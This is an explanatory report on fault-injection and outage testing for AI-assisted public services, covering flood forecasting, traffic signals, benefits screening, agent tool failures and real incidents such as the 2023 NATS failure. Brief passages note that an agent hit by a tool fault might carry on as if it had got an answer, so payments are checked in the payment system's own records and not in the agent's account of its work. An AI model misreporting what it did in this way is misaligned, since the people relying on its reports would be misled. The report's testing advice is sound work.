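- fill each gap with a zero and add a marker to show that the data are missing
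- convert each product into a common format and average whichever ones are available
- let the model learn how much weight to give each available product

Accuracy fell as more data went missing. The three methods declined by about the same amount on a common measure, the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, which is 1 for a perfect forecast and 0 for one no better than always predicting the average flow. Averaging did best overall by a small margin, and Google's working system uses it. The more elaborate method learned weights that mostly stayed close to a third for each product, so it largely amounted to averaging. When only one product remained, the averaging model was usually slightly less accurate than a model trained on that product alone.

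An agency could reasonably conclude that losing a weather provider need not stop its forecasts, but the test conditions were favourable. In the first experiment, each model was trained and tested with the same share of missing data, and the three products were of similar quality, which makes it easier for one to replace another. The software also had a record of exactly which data were missing. The study didn't test what happens when a provider resends yesterday's weather under today's date, which would be harder to handle.

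Removing a whole product resembles what weather services call *data denial*, formally known as "observing system experiments". A weather centre withholds some of its observations, such as aircraft reports, then reruns past forecasts and compares the results with forecasts that used all the observations. The loss of accuracy shows how much the missing observations improve the forecasts. Weather centres run such experiments regularly, according to *Using data assimilation tools to dissect GraphDOP* (2025), a study of an AI weather model. Many also compare incoming observations with their own forecasts to find faulty instruments, a check that could help a flood office detect drift.

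The county office could run its own version by removing each of its 14 gauges in turn from the records of the 20 floods, which takes 280 runs. The office could then rank the gauges to decide which ones should have a spare.

### Traffic signals without detectors

Traffic signals are harder to test than flood models because a bad decision changes the traffic the next decision has to handle. Recorded traffic can't show this effect, so researchers use simulators. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026), a controller that learned by trial and error reduced delays by 11 to 31 percent compared with well-tuned conventional signals. However, the study left imperfect data and sensor failures to future research, so an agency can't assume that the gains would hold if a detector broke.

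Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sim2Signal*, tested sensor failure. They trained controllers in one traffic simulator and ran them in another, after adjusting the simulators to give nearly the same results when there were no faults. They gave each lane's detector a 5, 20, 50 or 70 percent chance of failing for the whole run. In the median case, dead detectors lengthened travel times less than the study's two other sensor faults, random errors in the readings and detectors that covered only a short stretch of road.

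A test that stopped at 50 percent of detectors failed would have found almost no effect. At 70 percent, the learned controller took nearly twice as long as a simple timer. Each figure comes from a single run, so performance could start to drop sharply at a different failure rate, but an agency needs figures like these to decide when to use its fallback. At this junction, the signals should probably switch to fixed timing once more than half of the detectors have failed.

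Al Rafi and colleagues also tried methods meant to make controllers more robust. When sensors failed, even the best method for a given setting often left traffic slower than using no method. So an agency whose supplier offers a "fault-tolerant" version should test it alongside the ordinary one.

Detectors can also fail partially, missing some of the vehicles that pass. *Stability-Preserving Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneity-Aware Composite Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control* (2026) varied the share of lanes with faulty detectors and the share of vehicles those detectors missed, holding one at 30 percent while changing the other. Within the ranges tested, the share of lanes mattered much less than the share of vehicles missed. Planners who only test switching detectors off, and not making them miscount, may therefore be testing the less harmful problem.

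A design that protects against one fault can make another worse. *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control* (Rodrigues and Azevedo, 2019), an early study of the problem, describes a controller whose only queue data is the length of the longest queue in each group of lanes that share a green light. If one lane's detector stops working, the controller can use the queue in another lane. But a detector stuck at a high value would always report the longest queue, and the controller might keep giving a green light to an empty road. The controller also receives the time each direction has waited for a green light, which doesn't depend on detectors and should limit the damage. An agency with this design would still need to test both faults.

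Mei, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Approaches for Traffic Signal Control under Missing Data*, removed the data from whole junctions. In their simulation of 48 junctions in New York, fixed timing everywhere gave an average travel time of 1,100 seconds. They then used learned controllers wherever data were available and fixed timing elsewhere:

| Junctions without data | Learned control, with fixed timing where data are missing | Learned control everywhere, with estimates for the missing data |
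|---|---|---|
| 3 of 48 | 286 seconds | 193 seconds |
| 12 of 48 | 1,013 seconds | 317 seconds |

The estimates, which were based on traffic at neighbouring junctions, kept most of the benefit of learned control even when a quarter of the junctions had no sensors, whereas the mixed system lost nearly all of it. But the controllers had trained with those gaps in place, so the experiment shows how well a city can manage without sensors it never installed. A sudden loss of working sensors could be worse.

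### Do simulated faults resemble real ones?

All these tests rely on a system reacting to a simulated fault as it would to a real one. Agnihotri and colleagues checked this for driving by scoring models trained on ordinary street scenes, first on artificially damaged photographs and then on real ones taken at night and in fog, rain and snow. A correlation of 1 between the two sets of scores would mean that they rise together in a perfect straight line.

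| Simulated damage | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 kinds | All conditions | 0.76 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Changed brightness | Night | 0.27 |

The objection is therefore partly right. Simulated snow was a good guide to real snow even though it looked different to a human observer. Simulated fog was a poor guide to real fog, and simulated frost did better than simulated fog. Looking at the images would not have revealed these differences. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) also reports a strong overall correlation, but it uses the same two image collections, so it adds little independent support.

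Even a high correlation shows only that the models that do best on simulated damage tend to do best on real damage, not how much accuracy they lose there. A group of models could each lose 10 points in simulated snow and 30 in real snow, and the correlation would still be perfect. An agency can use such a test to choose between two products, but not to show that either one stays within its tolerance.

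Faulty readings from gauges and loops are easier to imitate than faulty photographs. A number that an engineer deleted has the same effect on the software as one that never arrived, as long as the gap takes the same form. Some gauges send an error code such as −999 instead of nothing, and a model might process it as a river level. Frozen and late readings are also easy to copy exactly. Drift and noise are harder to copy because real errors often depend on conditions. For example, debris may collect on a gauge only when the river is high.

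A partial solution is to inject faults into real measurements. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MDRC*, took an hour of readings from roadside sensors and disabled half of the channels so they could compare their software's reconstruction with what the sensors had measured. In separate simulations with missing sensors, the software reduced average travel time by 12.75 percent. But the software relies on another system to flag unreliable readings, so on its own it would do nothing about a silent failure.

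The most convincing way to check the simulation is to reproduce a real failure. If a gauge froze for six hours last March, the office can freeze the same gauge in the replica for the same six hours and compare the forecast errors with those from the real failure. A large difference would mean the simulation leaves something out. A log of real failures kept over several years would also show how long they last and which sensors fail together.

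### Losing many sensors at once

If two of the county's river gauges stand 200 metres apart, removing either one barely changes the forecast, because the other gives almost the same reading. A data denial experiment that removes one gauge at a time would therefore make both look nearly worthless. But removing both may leave the model with no information about that stretch of river, and a flood that reaches one gauge will probably reach the other.

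Mei and colleagues found a similar effect when they removed the data from two adjacent junctions. Every method they compared did worse than when the junctions with missing data were apart, except the one that used fixed timing wherever data were missing. This makes sense because fixed timing needs no data from neighbouring junctions, whereas the quality of an estimate depends on the readings around it.

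Simulating failures independently, as is usual, also makes it look too rare for many inputs to fail at once. Suppose each of the four river gauges is out of action on 2 percent of days. If the failures were independent, all four would be out together about once in 17,000 years. But if all four send their readings through the same phone mast, and a storm brings the mast down once a decade, the office will lose all four that often. Gauch and colleagues also removed weather products independently in their first experiment. With each product missing 10 percent of the time, all three are missing together on only one day in a thousand. A fault at a satellite or computing centre that all three providers use could remove them together for a week.

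Storms knock out sensors just when the forecast matters most, and they bring conditions that are rare in the training data. Average performance over a year hides how the system performs in storms, because most days are dry.

The county office should therefore use its map of what the service depends on to remove sensors in groups that share a weakness. It might remove everything on one power line, then everything on one phone mast, then every gauge below a certain height on the riverbank. It should run this test on recordings of the worst floods, removing groups in the order in which the water would reach the gauges. It can keep removing groups until the model exceeds the 30-centimetre tolerance, and check whether the forecast range widened before that point. Staff who take over then will still need river levels, but the road to the bridge where they would normally read them may be under water.

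## Testing against corrupted data

Errors in records about people are harder to spot than faulty sensor readings. A flood office can compare a doubtful gauge reading with those from nearby gauges, but one benefit claimant's income doesn't show what another's should be. Some errors in these records also leave every total and average unchanged.

Suppose a benefits office receives 10,000 claims a month and uses an AI model to screen them. For simplicity, the model immediately pays the 60 percent of claimants with a weekly income under £300 and sends the rest to a caseworker, who takes three weeks. Under the office's tolerance, no one who should be paid immediately may wait more than a week because of a data error. This test covers only accidental errors, because deliberate data poisoning belongs in the cyberattack test.

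### Damaging a copy of the records

The office can create each kind of accident in a replica by editing a copy of last month's files.

| Corruption | How to create it in the copy | Check that should catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing records | Cut the last 2,000 rows from a file | Compare the number of records sent with the number received |
| Duplicated records | Load one day's file twice | Look for repeated claim numbers |
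| Changed format or unit | Swap day and month, or enter monthly pay as weekly | Format and range checks, but only in part |
| Stale copy | Replace today's income table with last month's | Find the newest date inside the records, since a fresh copy of old data can carry today's date |
| Record joined to the wrong person | Swap the incomes of two claimants who share a name | Compare fields with one another, and use cases with known answers |
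| Computing error | Alter a few calculated results at random | Repeat a sample of calculations on another machine |

A *format rule* rejects a value of the wrong type, such as letters in the income field, and a *range check* rejects a value outside set limits, such as an age of 190. Both are easy to add and worth having, but they can miss many errors, such as dates whose day and month have been swapped. Of the 365 dates in a year, 221 fail the format rule after a swap because the day is above 12 and can't be a month. Another 12, such as 4 April, stay the same. The remaining 132 become other valid dates without a warning, as when 3 April becomes 4 March. Staff who correct only the rejected records will leave more than a third of the dates wrong.

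Computing errors can be just as hard to notice. A computer stores the number 1,200 as a row of binary digits, and if a fault flips the first digit, the number becomes 176. A monthly rent of £176 is low but possible, so it passes the range check. Engineers usually protect files with a *checksum*, a short number calculated from the contents, which will almost certainly no longer match if the contents change. But if the processor made a mistake in calculating the contents, the checksum will match the wrong result. The Facebook fault that returned a size of zero for intact files was a processor error of this kind. Repeating the calculation on the same machine may not reveal the fault either, because such errors can be intermittent.

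### The stability index

The third usual check compares distributions. If 30 percent of claimants normally earn under £150 a week, a month in which 55 percent do deserves a look. Banks have long used the *population stability index* (PSI) to monitor credit scores in this way. It divides the values into ranges, called bins, and adds up one term for each bin:

PSI = Σ (aᵢ − eᵢ) × ln(aᵢ / eᵢ)

Here aᵢ is the actual share of records in bin i and eᵢ is the expected share. The two factors always have the same sign, so no term is negative and a rise in one bin cannot cancel a fall in another. By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 is a small change and a value above 0.25 is a large one.

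Suppose the office expects 30 percent of claimants under £150, 30 percent from £150 to £300, and 40 percent above £300. If the actual shares are 40, 30 and 30 percent, the index is 0.1 × ln(0.40/0.30) + 0 − 0.1 × ln(0.30/0.40), or about 0.06, which is too small to worry about by the rule of thumb.

Now suppose a payroll company that supplies the incomes of 5 percent of claimants starts sending monthly pay in the weekly field, which pushes all of them above £300. The shares become 28.5, 28.5 and 43 percent, and the index is about 0.004. Yet 500 people have the wrong income on file, and 300 of them now wait three weeks for money they should have had at once. Calculating the index separately for each supplier would expose this error immediately. (It would in fact break the formula, because two bins would be empty and the logarithm of zero is undefined. Software usually substitutes a tiny share,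 which produces a very large index.)

Splitting the data by supplier doesn't help if the right values are attached to the wrong people. This can happen when someone sorts one column of a spreadsheet and leaves the others in place. With four claimants, the result might be:

| Claimant | True weekly income | Income after the shuffle | Right outcome | Actual outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | £120 | £450 | Paid at once | Caseworker |
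| B | £450 | £120 | Caseworker | Paid at once |
| C | £200 | £610 | Paid at once | Caseworker |
| D | £610 | £200 | Caseworker | Paid at once |

All four outcomes are wrong, but the column still holds the same four numbers, so its average, range and distribution haven't changed and the index is exactly zero. The share of claims paid at once is also still half. In the full set of 10,000, a random shuffle would give the wrong outcome to 48 percent of claimants (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). About 2,400 people on low incomes would wait, and about 2,400 others would get money too soon. A manager who watched only the monthly totals would have no reason to investigate.

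Comparing related fields can reveal that a column has been shuffled. If rent exceeds income in 3 percent of genuine claims, that share should jump once the shuffle pairs low incomes with other people's rents. However, the method works only if the shuffled column is related to another field, and a column of bank account numbers may not be.

A more general remedy is to use known cases, which are invented claimants whose correct outcomes the office has worked out by hand. They have to enter where real claims enter, so that they pass through the same files and joins, and the office has to block any real payment to them. Some should share a name and date of birth, because software is most likely to mix up those records. After a full shuffle, ten known cases would almost certainly reveal the problem, but rarer errors need many more. If an error gives a share s of claimants the wrong outcome at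 random, n known cases will catch it with probability 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ. For an error that affects one claimant in a hundred, ten cases have about a 10 percent chance of catching it, and the office would need about 300 for a 95 percent chance.

### One flight plan, two systems

A check can also work and still leave the public without a service, as happened on 28 August 2023, one of the busiest days of the year, when British air traffic control's software for processing flight plans stopped. The software wasn't AI, and the Los Angeles to Paris flight plan that stopped it contained no errors, according to the Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024).

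A flight plan lists waypoints, the named places along a route. Eurocontrol, which distributes flight plans in Europe, converted this one to a standard format and added extra waypoints. The British software then had to find where the aircraft would enter and leave UK airspace. It found the entry point but rejected two candidates for the exit because they were not in the airline's original plan. It then tried Deauville, in France, whose code is DVL. The original plan included the code DVL, but for Devil's Lake in North Dakota. The software treated the two as the same place and calculated that the aircraft would leave UK airspace long before entering it.

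This error is the aviation equivalent of joining a record to the wrong person. A check across fields found that the route was impossible, and the software disconnected itself, as its designers intended, to keep bad data from the controllers. The backup took over, received the same plan and disconnected too. The sequence took about 20 seconds. The backup had its own room, power supply and data feed, but it ran the same software, which made the fault a common-cause failure.

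Restarting didn't help because the plan stayed at the front of the queue until the software finished processing it. The software never finished, so each new connection delivered the same plan again. The engineers took more than four hours to call in the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, which estimated that it found a solution within 30 minutes of being called in. Meanwhile, staff could enter only about 60 plans an hour by hand, compared with 700 to 800 plans in a typical busy hour. The failure affected over 700,000 passengers and others, and probably cost between £75 million and £100 million. No safety incident resulted directly from it.

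The manufacturer and NATS, the air traffic company, argued that nobody could reasonably have foreseen such an unusual combination, and the software had already processed over 15 million plans without encountering it. The review panel was more critical. NATS's design document had specified software that could handle duplicate waypoints, but the programmers missed the necessary logic and the acceptance tests didn't reveal the gap. But a tester who only tried a few duplicate codes would probably have missed the fault, because it also depended on which waypoints the airline had listed and which ones Eurocontrol had added.

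Fault injection doesn't require that much foresight. A tester can send any record that the software is bound to reject, such as a claim to the benefits office with a future date of birth, and see whether it stops the whole service. The same test shows whether the backup also receives the record, whether the record returns after a restart, and whether anyone on duty knows how to remove it.

The obvious improvement is to *quarantine* the bad record, setting it aside and processing the rest. NATS objected that the software couldn't detect whether one flight plan was faulty or many, and Frequentis Comsoft stressed that later messages may update an earlier one, so losing the first can corrupt the rest. The panel still thought the design should have offered something better than a complete stop. A benefits office could probably meet both concerns by quarantining individual claims, along with any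 later messages about them, and stopping if it quarantines more than, say, 20 in an hour.

### The missing COVID-19 cases

England had the opposite problem three years earlier, when its contact tracing service kept running with thousands of cases missing. Contact tracers phoned people who had tested positive, asked whom they had met and told those contacts to isolate. Between 25 September and 2 October 2020, some positive results did not reach the tracers. Fetzer and Graeber, in *Does Contact Tracing Work?*, put the loss at 15,841 cases, around 15 to 20 percent of all cases in England, and blame an Excel spreadsheet that cut off the data at its row limit. *Evaluating the impact on health outcomes of an event* counts 15,861 cases and describes data files that failed to import from the laboratory system. These faults would need different checks, because counting files would catch a file that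 never loaded, but catching one that loaded only in part requires counting rows.

On 2 October, the last day of the error, the government's dashboard reported 6,968 new cases and left out another 4,786, according to the Times & Star, so about two in five were missing. But the reported number didn't look obviously wrong next to an average of around 8,200 a day in late September. The rows that did arrive were all valid, so they would have passed format and range checks. Comparing the number of records sent with the number received, the simplest check in the table, would have exposed the loss on the first day.

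The public couldn't have reported the problem either, because people who tested positive got their results as normal and their contacts didn't know that anyone should have phoned them. In *Witness Statement of Haroona Irshad-Franklin* (2025), the leader of the tracing team told the official COVID-19 inquiry that the monitoring system hadn't picked up the missing cases.

Her account of the repair is at least as useful to a test planner. Someone released the delayed records to the tracers without consulting her team, so nobody had estimated the extra work or arranged staff for it. She brought in 6,500 extra hours of work over the weekend. The tracers took around 48 hours to deal with about 80 percent of the cases, and by then most of the rest were too old to be worth contacting. On 9 October she was still asking ministers for more staff, partly because new infections were rising, and she expected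 to clear the backlog by the 17th.

How much harm the delay did is disputed. By chance, the error hit some areas harder than others, and Fetzer and Graeber compared what happened next in those areas. *Non-Technical Summary*, a short account of their work, links the error to more than 1,500 deaths. However, *Effectiveness of non-pharmaceutical interventions as implemented in the UK*, a review of pandemic measures, found one high-quality natural experiment on a failure of the tracing system and rated its result "not suggestive" of an effect. An agency can learn from the case without settling this dispute, but it should be wary of quoting the number of deaths as fact.

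Neither failure involved AI, but most AI systems depend on the same kind of files, queues and joins. Even an accurate model can't score a claim that never reaches it. The flight plan software stopped because a programmer had written a rule against impossible routes, but a model that has learned from examples usually has no such rule, so the same mix-up in a benefits office would more likely go unnoticed. The office therefore has to check data against its own rules before the model receives it, and test those checks.

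### Language models and damaged tables

Language models might seem a way round this problem, since they can in principle notice that a date or an income makes no sense. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RADAR*, tested whether they do. The researchers collected 53 questions about real tables, on subjects such as health and education, and wrote programs that damaged the tables in five ways. The damage affected at most a tenth of the rows, but always enough to make a careless calculation come out wrong. For each damaged table they also made a repaired version, which supplied the right answer. The models could write and run code, and their instructions explicitly warned them about all five kinds of damage. These are the percentages of exactly right answers for three of the nine models:

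| State of the table | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 100 | 85 | 98 |
| Missing values | 51 | 74 | 38 |
| Placeholders and obvious errors, such as 9999 | 55 | 55 | 42 |
| Implausible extremes | 83 | 65 | 60 |
| Mixed formats | 79 | 74 | 74 |
| Contradictions between fields | 41 | 45 | 30 |

Contradictions, such as a journey that ends before it starts, lowered all three models' scores the most. The models' ranking also changed. An agency that chose o4-mini for its perfect score on clean tables would have got much worse results on tables with missing values than one that chose Gemini 2.5 Pro.

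These models date from 2025, and newer ones probably do better, which is a reason to repeat the test. The percentages also overstate everyday error rates, because the researchers corrupted the data where it would change the answer. Each question had one correct repair, whereas a real caseworker may face several reasonable ones.

With code, o4-mini was right 68 percent of the time when the correct repair was to drop the damaged row, but only 45 percent when it had to work out the correct value from other fields. Gu and colleagues also saw models apply generic routines, such as deleting every row with a gap, without identifying what was wrong. That may be acceptable when the question is about average taxi fares, but it is worrying for public services such as a benefits office, where deleting a row could remove someone's application for money.

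Table size also affected accuracy when the models had to answer without running code. Their accuracy fell to nearly zero on the largest tables, while models that could run code held steady. A supplier's demonstration on a table of twenty rows is therefore poor evidence of how a system will perform on a file with thousands.

Even changes that preserve the data's meaning can cause errors. *GLEAN* (2026) reports results for two older models built to answer questions about tables. They were tested on RobuT, a collection of altered tables and questions. According to *An Empirical Investigation of Robustness in Large Language Models under Tabular Distortions* (2026), RobuT changes rows and columns without changing what they mean. One model's share of exact answers fell from 47 to 34 percent and the other's from 26 to 18 percent. Abbreviations were among the most damaging changes. An agency should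 therefore test how its system handles renamed columns, even if any clerk would understand the new names.

Chatbots that look up documents before they answer need a similar test. The office could take 20 rules that changed this year, replace the current leaflets in the replica's library with last year's and ask a question about each rule. It should then repeat the questions with both the old and new leaflets in the library, because that accident is more likely. Each time, it should record whether the chatbot uses the current leaflet, mixes the two or warns that they conflict.

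### Correcting the decisions

Cleaning the data doesn't reverse the decisions the office has already made with them, so the exercise should continue until staff have found and corrected the wrong ones. Suppose planners inject the monthly-pay error into the replica on 3 March and staff notice it on the 20th. In those 17 days the model has handled about 5,700 claims. About 280 had the wrong income, and about 170 of those claimants should have been paid immediately.

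Staff first need a clean copy. Every nightly backup since 3 March contains the error, so an office that keeps backups for only 14 days no longer has a clean one and must rebuild the table from the payroll company's records. If a copy from 2 March exists, restoring it also erases 17 days of genuine changes, such as new addresses, which staff must put back without the error. Staff can then use the known cases and the record counts to confirm that the restored system works.

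To find the affected claimants, the office reruns the 5,700 decisions on the clean data and lists the ones that differ. It can do this only if it kept a record of each decision, the data behind it and the model version used. If the model can give different answers to the same input, as language models often do, the office should first run the clean data twice. If those two runs differ on 1 percent of decisions, about 57 claims will appear on the list by chance. People whose records went missing won't appear on the list, because the model never made a decision about them. The office has to find them by comparing its files with the original applications.

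The planners know which 170 people the staff should find. If the staff find only 150, the procedure would have left the other 20 waiting with no explanation.

The final step is to reopen the claims, pay the money, and inform any other department that received the wrong result. If caseworkers can reopen 40 claims a day, 170 claims will take more than four days, so someone has to decide which to reopen first. The oldest cases were the least worth pursuing in contact tracing, but they may be the most urgent in a benefits office, where a person who has gone 17 days without money may already owe rent. However, that person's payment is already past the one-week tolerance, while someone whose claim went wrong yesterday could still be paid in time.

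## Testing against outages and the return to manual work

An outage is usually easier to notice than a corrupted record, but callers still suffer if staff can't work without the software. A test therefore has to cover how the software behaves when something it relies on stops, and how well staff do the job by hand. The main example is again the invented dispatch centre, which receives 60 calls an hour and can handle 80 with its AI assistant but only 45 without it.

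### What can stop

| What fails | Complete loss | Slow or partial loss | How to cause it on a replica |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Screens and phones go dark | The generator runs the computers but not their cooling | Cut the supply, then run on the generator for hours |
| Network | No data gets in or out | One message in five disappears | Block the connection, then drop messages at random |
| Cloud service | The assistant and its records vanish | Staff can read records but not save them | Withdraw all access, then only the right to save |
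| The provider's model | Every request fails | The provider caps the number of requests, or its safety filter rejects calls about violence | Send back the provider's own error messages |
| Outside database | Address search fails | A search takes 40 seconds | Put a dummy database in its place |
| A system that managers switch off | The whole service goes offline | The public loses access but staff keep theirs | Order a shutdown and time it |

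Slowness can be harder to handle than a complete stop, because nobody knows when to give up on the system. Suppose the centre has ten call-takers, and each call takes seven and a half minutes with the assistant and 13 minutes and 20 seconds without it. At 60 calls an hour, a queue forms if a slow assistant adds more than two and a half minutes to each call. But working by hand is faster only once the delay exceeds five minutes and 50 seconds. Between those two points, staff should keep using the slow assistant while the centre calls in more people.

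The planners can check both figures on the replica by adding delay in steps. They may also find a badly chosen *timeout*, the time the software waits for a reply before treating a request as failed. A ten-minute timeout may suit an overnight report but is too long for an ambulance call.

An assistant that keeps failing and coming back may be worse than one that stays down, because staff have to change methods in the middle of calls. The centre could decide in advance that after three failures in an hour, staff will work by hand until an engineer confirms the repair.

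### When an agent's tools fail

The dispatch assistant only gives advice. An *AI agent* also acts, using *tools*, which are other programs that let it look up a record, book an appointment or send a payment. If a tool stops responding, the agent might try again, alert a person, or carry on as if it had received an answer.

Researchers have only recently begun to test systematically how AI agents cope with outages. *ReliabilityBench* (2026), a set of tests with adjustable faults, lists six earlier benchmarks for comparison. Five of them, including the programming benchmark SWE-bench, inject no faults, and the sixth does so only in part. A high score on most of these older benchmarks is therefore weak evidence of how an agent will perform during an outage.

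*Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo and Owotogbe, 2026) describes a program that sits between an agent and its tools and interferes with the messages they exchange through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting them. The faults could be permanent, brief or intermittent, and the researchers could repeat the same schedule of faults. They tested 1,350 conditions, which combined two sizes of an open AI model, three kinds of agent software and three fault settings. Faults cut the average score for completing the task from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. The larger model (120 billion parameters) kept no greater share of its fault-free score than the smaller one (20 billion).

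The larger model still completed 91.1 percent of tasks under faults, so a manager who counted only finished tasks would probably have missed most of the damage. However, most of the faults were permanent, and an agent can't do much with a tool that never comes back, so the drop is closer to what an agency should expect on a very bad day than on an ordinary one. Both models also came from the same family, and the strongest current models might cope better.

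*Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) describes a wider range of faults. Besides timeouts and unavailable tools, it includes garbled or partial replies, changed data formats, out-of-date information and contradictory evidence. Each tool-using step has a set chance of a fault, from 0 to 50 percent, so the risk grows with the number of steps. At 10 percent per step, a ten-step task has a 65 percent chance of at least one fault. If a supplier claims that its agent tolerates "10 percent faults", the agency should ask whether that means steps or tasks. Every method in the comparison faced the same schedule of faults, so none had an easier run by chance. In a separate test, a tool returned a wrong but plausible answer. An agency needs both tests, because an agent that handles error messages well may still accept a false result.

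Timeouts create a problem for agents that handle money. If a benefits agent asks the payment system to send £300 and gets no reply, the money may or may not have gone out. The agent risks paying twice if it tries again and not at all if it doesn't. Engineers usually give each payment a unique number so that repeating the request has no further effect, a property called *idempotency*. This prevents a double payment, but someone still has to find out what happened and complete any remaining steps, such as sending the claimant a letter. The title of a fault-injection study of agents' actions, *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (2026), makes the same distinction.

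Testers should therefore cut the connection once before the payment system receives the request and once after it has paid but before it replies. They should then count the payments in the payment system's own records instead of relying on the agent's account. They also need to confirm that the agent tried to use the broken tool, since an agent that never encounters the fault will pass. *SSCBench* (2026) addresses whether fault-injection tests of agents are sound evidence.

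### A four-hour outage

Suppose the dispatch assistant is down from 18:00 to 22:00, calls arrive at a steady average of 60 an hour, and staff can answer 45. The queue grows by 15 calls an hour. A new caller's wait is the length of the queue divided by 45 calls an hour. After 15 minutes, the queue averages 3.75 calls and the wait reaches five minutes, the longest the centre tolerates.

By 22:00, 60 calls are waiting. The assistant's return raises capacity to 80 calls an hour, but 60 new calls arrive each hour, so the queue shrinks by 20 an hour and takes three hours to clear. About 385 people call between 18:15 and 00:40 and face a wait of more than five minutes, and many of them call after the engineers have fixed the fault.

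The longest wait is an hour, for someone who calls at 21:00 with 45 calls ahead. Someone who calls at 22:00 has 60 calls ahead but waits only 45 minutes, because staff are working faster by then.

The time until the wait exceeds the tolerance is:

t = W × m / (a − m)

W is the longest acceptable wait, m is the number of calls an hour that staff can handle by hand, and a is the number that arrive. Small changes in m have a large effect:

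| Calls an hour by hand | Time until the tolerance breaks | Calls waiting after four hours | Time to clear the queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 minutes | 80 | 4 hours |
| 45 | 15 minutes | 60 | 3 hours |
| 50 | 25 minutes | 40 | 2 hours |
| 55 | 55 minutes | 20 | 1 hour |

If practice raised the manual rate from 45 to 50, the centre would have ten more minutes to call in help and a third fewer callers waiting at the end. If the rate fell to 40 because staff were out of practice, the centre would have five minutes less to call in help.

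Real calls come in bursts, so some people would wait too long even before 18:15. Others would hang up and redial, which adds calls but no new patients. The calculation also treats all calls alike, but one of the 60 people waiting may be with someone who has stopped breathing. Staff could answer every call immediately, ask whether the patient is breathing and put the less urgent callers on hold. At 20 seconds a call, this would take 20 minutes of staff time an hour, about 3 percent of the time ten call-takers have.

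A neighbouring centre could take the overflow, but if it uses the same provider, it has lost its assistant too.

### The San Francisco blackout

A system can also keep working but overwhelm the people who back it up. On 20 December 2025, a power failure hit nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there, is a private company, but its cars refer some decisions to people, as many public agencies' systems do.

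According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes send a request for confirmation first. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. However, so many cars sent requests at about the same time that a backlog built up, and some of the delays added to the congestion. As the outage went on and officials urged residents to stay off the roads, the company paused the service and had the cars pull over, then return to their depots in waves.

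This is the company's own account, and it gives no figure for how many cars stopped or for how long. But Waymo does acknowledge a problem that a test of a single car would have missed. It introduced the confirmation requests when its service was young, and they had worked during smaller outages. Suppose helpers can answer 100 requests an hour and normally get 40. If a blackout triples the requests to 120, the backlog grows by 20 an hour even though every car and helper is following the plan.

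Waymo's remedy is to give the cars more information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". This should shorten the backlog, but it also removes some human checks when street conditions are most unusual. The company would need to test the cars' own decisions as well as the length of the backlog.

An agency can run a similar test by replaying an ordinary day on a replica of the system and multiplying the share of cases that the AI refers to staff by two, five and ten. It also has to decide what the system should do if nobody answers. Waiting for staff is more disruptive for a driverless car, which can hold up a fire engine if it stops in the road, than for a chatbot, which delays one person.

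### Services that officials switched off

Managers may shut down a working system because they no longer think it is safe. Britain did this twice in the autumn of 2026. Neither shutdown followed an AI failure in the services themselves, but both show what happens when people suddenly have to manage without the systems.

After the discovery of serious flaws in PHP, a programming language behind most websites, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) told organisations to prepare for fixes due on 21 October and to consider taking a system offline if they couldn't repair it immediately. LBC's *Websites across whole internet may go dark* reports a security company's warning that automatic updates to WordPress, a popular program for running websites, would not install the PHP fix. Website owners therefore had to find out who was responsible for updating their servers. An agency could practise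 this on an ordinary working day by asking who could repair each service by that evening and who could shut it down.

The day after the fixes were due, a minister told the House of Lords that 32 government services were unavailable and four were partly unavailable, largely as a precaution. According to LBC's *Thirty-two Government services offline amid PHP cybersecurity issue*, the prime minister's office said that the shutdown had not affected any large critical services, but it didn't provide a list. The services' managers had some warning, and a planned shutdown gives an agency time to tell the public and print what staff will need.

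DWP, the benefits department, had less time when it detected the intrusion of 26 November. It took its online services down around 21:00 that evening, according to a journalist quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Welfare and Pension Services Taken Offline Following Cyber Incident*. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said AI tools appeared to have enabled the attack, but the government had not identified any particular tool, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*.

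The department said it had "well-rehearsed plans for these scenarios", according to London Loves Business' *State pension and Universal Credit portals remain offline*. Regular payments, about 2.5 million a day, continued, but IBTimes UK reports that the responsible minister, Pat McFadden, said payments clear several days in advance. An afternoon's exercise could therefore show payments going out as normal without showing whether the department can prepare new ones. Planners should find out how long the already cleared payments would last and simulate a longer outage.

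The telephone was the main substitute for the website, but reports differ on how many staff the department moved from other work to answer it. UA.News' *UK Department for Work and Pensions deploys 600 staff after cyberattack*, citing the BBC, gives 600, while the Czech outlet Volný gives 1,400. Volný also notes that these staff were away from their usual posts, so part of the backlog may appear only after engineers repair the systems. An exercise that reassigns staff should therefore measure delays in the offices they leave.

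People could also visit a jobcentre, a local office that deals with benefits. But the day after the shutdown, the civil service union PCS called for all jobcentres to close because staff who had lost some of their systems couldn't carry out the necessary security checks. Part of the fallback therefore depended on the computers it was supposed to replace.

DWP also waived penalties for lapses that the attack caused and promised to backdate new claims where appropriate. Penalties from before the attack stayed in force. A waiver costs little and can protect people like Jacob Dwight, who had missed a meeting. But staff have to work out which lapses the outage caused, and an exercise could give them twenty invented cases to sort. Backdating doesn't help someone who needs food this week, so urgent claims still need a person to handle them.

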